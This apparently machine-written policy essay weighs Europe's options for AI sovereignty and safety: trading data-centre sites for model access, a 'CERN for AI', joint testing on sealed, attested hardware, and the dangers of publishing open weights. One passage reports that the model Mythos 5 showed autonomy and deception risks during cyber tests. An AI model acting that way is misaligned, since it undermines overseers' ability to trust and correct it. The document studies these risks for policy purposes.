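Two days before von der Leyen's speech in September 2026, a group of economists, former politicians and AI researchers published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). The economist Monika Schnitzer convened the group, which includes Margrethe Vestager, the EU's former competition commissioner, and Yoshua Bengio. The group took no money from companies, governments or EU institutions. Industry experts could comment on drafts but not vote.

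By transformative AI, the group means AI that changes the economy, science and geopolitics much faster than any earlier technology. According to Nič (2026), in *Evropa a špičková AI*, the reasoning rests on four claims that the group itself calls contestable:

- such AI could arrive within a few years;
- access to the best models will then be crucial to sovereignty and prosperity;
- Europe has no secure access to them;
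- Europe will therefore depend on the decisions of foreign governments and companies.

The June suspension is good evidence for the third claim. The first claim is the most doubtful, but some of the recommendations, such as faster permits and better cyberdefence, would be useful even if that claim is wrong.

The strategy has three pillars: access to frontier AI, economic strength, and safety. It concentrates on access to foreign models because the group estimates that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion in the first three years, and thinks a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst option.

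Its central proposal is to trade computing sites for access to AI models. American and Chinese developers are short of sites where they can quickly build and connect data centres. A European government would offer land, a grid connection and a fast permit. In return, the developer would promise Europeans the same access as customers in its home country, including to restricted programmes like the one through which Anthropic first shared Mythos. A developer that broke the contract would lose its favourable electricity supply and, in an extreme case, its chips.

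The group wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. In trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), Schnitzer says this requires another 45 gigawatts of power and about €1.3 trillion, more than European companies can pay. The strategy's more than 40 recommendations also include bringing technical experts into EU institutions, protecting critical infrastructure, and making Europe the market leader in testing and safety technology. manage it's *Rechenleistung, Resilienz, Souveränität* also lists preparation for cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control. Willing member states would also use Europe's supply-chain strengths as leverage, above all the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print advanced chips, as Stanciuc reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026).

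Protecting hospitals and power grids most clearly serves both aims, since it helps against an attack with any model, wherever it comes from. The guarantee of access is weaker because a contract binds the developer but not the US government. In June, Anthropic would have had to break either the contract or American law. The threat of losing a data centre would give the company a strong reason to lobby against an order blocking access, but it might still fail. The Centre for Future Generations' *The Geopolitics of AGI* doubts that ASML and the European market give Europe much influence in practice, partly because other governments may worry about the spread of very powerful AI.

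More data centres could also speed up AI development. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) treats this as an open question that depends partly on whether companies would have built the same capacity elsewhere. This creates a problem for the strategy, because the harder it is for companies to build elsewhere, the more bargaining power Europe has, but also the more its sites add to the world's computing power.

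It is also unclear how such deals would affect enforcement. The Future Society reports the argument that developers who rely on European data centres will have more reason to obey European rules. But a government that has traded land for access has more to lose if the Commission fines its partner.

The Commission has taken up the target of 15% by 2030, but not yet the trade. Cuomo reports that von der Leyen and the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a plan with that target on 30 November. The Commission's July cybersecurity plan includes measures on accessing and evaluating frontier models, but no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Neither plan requires developers to serve Europe. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the strategy's research leads, told the careers non-profit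 80,000 Hours that a country able to build a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would have a good basis for asking for equal access.

### A "CERN for AI"

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European countries share equipment that none of them would buy alone. In September 2024, the think tank International Center for Future Generations (now the Centre for Future Generations, or CFG) proposed a similar laboratory in *CERN for AI*, with a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. The laboratory would mainly research how to make AI trustworthy, pursuing several lines of research at once. CFG wants the EU, member countries and companies to provide most of the money. The laboratory would also earn money by licensing technology and renting out computing time, according to the follow-up paper, *Building CERN for AI*.

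A rival plan, euRobotics' *Moonshot proposal*, calls for about €100 billion of public money over six years. That is 12 times CERN's annual budget each year, while CFG's laboratory would cost seven or eight times that budget.

The main safety objection to a new laboratory is that it would add another competitor to a race. euRobotics gives grounds for this objection by calling for Europe to join "a race that we cannot afford to lose". A public laboratory whose funders expect it to win has the same reason to hurry as a private one. Its funders may not want it to slow down either. In September, a spokesman for Germany's digital ministry rejected a halt to AI development in Europe as unworkable, trend.at reports.

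Supporters reply that Europe can't make AI safer just by buying it. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, want medium-sized economies to build frontier models together. They point out that Mythos 5, which Europe was keen to use, showed alarming behaviour during cyber tests in July. The UK's AI Security Institute said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly without specific prompting. A customer can refuse to use such a model, but only its developer can train it differently. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership of democracies would not favour safety by default, and would only make it possible to develop AI outside the commercial competition.

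Whether the laboratory joins the race depends largely on its budget. CFG's figure for that budget is about 4% of what Schnitzer's group thinks catching up would cost. A laboratory of that size would put little pressure on OpenAI, but it would not replace OpenAI's models either. According to Reed, Leicht estimates that a frontier effort by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, which is less than the estimate from Schnitzer's group but still many times CFG's figure. Governments could therefore fund safety research for a moderate sum, but independence would require an enormous one, and funding it would make the race objection serious.

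Better technology might make it easier for countries to cooperate. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model. This would let countries pool their existing chips but would not give them more. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models.

France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch a non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative in early 2026, according to CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative*. By April, the Commission's projects also included "a frontier AI grand challenge" (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*). These plans show interest, but they don't show that governments would spend €30 billion. Some potential supporters have other priorities. In October, a coalition of entrepreneurs and scientists asked EU leaders for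 flagship research institutions, but the first heading in its letter was "Simplification over Suffocation" (The54, *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution*, 2026).

### Is AI made in Europe automatically responsible?

Plans for European laboratories and models often assume that European developers will build European values into their models. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, criticises this assumption in *Is AI made in Europe automatically responsible AI?* (2026). It finds that EuroStack and the Dutch National AI Delta Plan both promise AI that follows European values but do not explain how developers should put them into practice. TNO also sees a contradiction in promising these values while asking governments to relax the rules that protect them. In its view, responsible AI requires clear laws, explicit methods and organisations that apply them.

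*A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, similarly criticizes the EU's own strategy for stressing European values while largely copying the American model of building computing infrastructure.

TNO's doubts are based on missing plans rather than measurements of how European models behave. Running the same safety tests on European and American models would be a better check. But the record supports those doubts. Mistral lobbied against binding duties in 2023 and for a delay in 2025, and the gigafactory tender has no criterion for frontier safety. The AI Act also applies the same requirements to foreign models on the EU market as to European ones, so European origin adds no safety duty.

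The AI Office's right of entry and the EU's whistleblower protections cover offices in Europe. This makes European developers easier to hold to the rules, provided that the rules still exist and the Commission is willing to enforce them against a European champion.

### Testing models together

Many coalition proposals have little to do with safety. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, wants medium-sized powers to pool their strengths in the supply chain and use them to bargain for access before they try to build frontier models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests binding agreements to buy from one another. Members of a more modest coalition for testing would examine models, check developers' claims and warn one another about incidents, as the Commission has promised to do with Canada and the United Kingdom.

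A shared test site could solve a practical problem. Outside testers need deep access to a model, but developers fear that its weights will leak. The Future Society describes a sealed group of computers that would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer loads the model onto the computers, and the weights never leave them.
2. The chips produce a cryptographic certificate of the software they are running.
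3. The system records a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations.
4. The testers use both records to confirm that each answer came from the model and settings the developer named.

The checks slow the computers by only about 1%. They show only that the testers examined the right model, not that the model is safe. That would still have been useful in the EU's tests of Mythos 5, where it is unclear which safeguards were active.

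A few dozen to a few hundred chips would probably be enough. At an assumed €30,000 each, 200 chips would cost €6 million, and 50 staff at €150,000 each would cost €7.5 million a year. If foreign developers kept their weights in European data centres anyway, a sealed section there would be easier to negotiate than a separate site. Host governments could require a sealed section as a condition of the permit, so that trading land for access also served safety.

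Early warning needs cooperation across borders because an American company's AI agent can attack a German website. The Future Society recommends a network through which governments, international bodies and developers would detect and respond to incidents together. Its success would depend on how much they were willing to tell one another about security failures.

A coalition of testers can help governments assess AI models for themselves, which matters for sovereignty too. In June, the EU had no test results of its own to show whether Washington or Anthropic was right about Fable 5. However, such a coalition can't keep a hospital's software running when a supplier withdraws.

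The coalition would still need developers to cooperate, or a member that can compel them. Of the partners the Commission named, only the EU has that power, and it would need confidentiality agreements to share what it learned. Even so, the case for joint testing is the strongest of the four, because it costs little and does not require Europe to build a frontier model.

### The case for European open-weight models

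Mistral sells governments and companies control over their AI, and open weights are the most direct way to provide it. A hospital that has downloaded a model can adapt it, run it on its own computers, and keep using it whatever the US government decides. The hospital would also keep its copy if an American company bought Mistral and changed the terms for future models. The controversy over Microsoft's investment in Mistral is a reason to value that protection.

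Mensch's comparison of models to programming languages is also an argument for openness, as is the French AI and Digital Council's point about independent audits. The Commission is sympathetic, and its *Apply AI* strategy encourages public bodies to buy European, with a focus on open source.

The argument for an open model is stronger than the argument for a European one, because Washington can't switch off a downloaded Chinese model either. Choosing a European developer mainly improves the chance of getting future versions and gives European regulators a company they can question. Whichever model it downloads, the hospital will still need chips, and its copy will become outdated.

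Quality is another limit. TNO says that European and open-source models still lag in many areas, and CFG puts European models six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. Customers seem to care about this gap, since Nič reports that the market pays a hundred times as much for access to American frontier models as for a European "fast follower". A year-old model may be adequate for translating letters, but *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* argues that even a short lead can be a great advantage in cyberdefence. Open European models would therefore not have made up for losing Mythos.

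### Why publishing the most capable models is dangerous

When users of a hosted model find a dangerous use, the developer can add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model. Anthropic added such a filter to Fable 5 before bringing it back. None of this works on a model that people run on their own computers. They can leave out the filter and retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer will not see what they do with it. The Commission can order a recall under the AI Act, but this would only stop new downloads from sites that obey, and people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

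In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht objects even to a European developer that stays four months behind the frontier and publishes everything, because defenders would have only four months to prepare before terrorists and hostile governments got the same abilities. He also doubts that the United States would accept a policy that undercut its most valuable AI companies so quickly.

The length of the delay matters a great deal. Suppose trusted defenders need nine months (an invented figure) with a new model to find and fix the software flaws it can exploit.

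| An equally capable open-weight model appears after | Attackers have it before the defences are ready for |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | No time |

Because Europe currently trails the frontier, a new Mistral model would add little or moderate risk of this kind, and less if a Chinese developer was about to publish a similar model. If Mistral published after six months and the Chinese developer after eight, Mistral would be responsible for two extra months of exposure. But a developer can always claim that someone else would have published soon, and if every developer reasons this way, the delay before publication disappears.

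The conflict between sovereignty and safety will grow if European developers succeed, because a model good enough to replace the best American ones could also do the damage that safety advocates fear.

Biological weapons are a harder case than cyberattacks. A company can fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can quickly protect a whole population against a new pathogen. Delaying a model's release by a few months helps much less against biological weapons, so there is a case for withholding a model that could help someone make them, even if its hacking skills are no longer exceptional.

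### Withholding only the most capable models

A developer could publish the weights of most of its models and withhold only those of models that cross a danger threshold. Before each release, it would remove the model's safeguards and train it further on dangerous tasks, as an attacker might, and then test it. If the model gave criminals much more help than freely available models already do, the developer would keep the weights private and offer the model as a hosted service. It could publish the weights later, once defences had improved.

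Mistral has kept models closed before, including Mistral Large, so it would not have to give up a principle it has always followed.

Keeping models closed would reduce Europe's independence less than it might seem. A European company running a closed model in European data centres could still cut off a hospital, but the US government would find it much harder to do so, especially if the company did not rely on American cloud services. The developer could also give copies to a few vetted users, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency or power grid operators, which need a copy that nobody can switch off but don't need the model to be public. They would have to guard their copies well, since a single theft could have the same result as publication.

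CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends funding research to harden models so that they are safer to release openly. Developers currently have to assume that someone will remove an open model's safeguards. If they could make dangerous abilities very difficult to restore, they might be able to release more capable models openly.

The law already provides part of this system, because its duties on models with systemic risk also apply to open-weight ones. But each company sets its own limit, and Mistral earns money by offering openness. For open-weight models, there is a good case for bringing back the common scale of danger that the code's drafters dropped, because a company that sets its limit too high cannot correct the mistake after release.
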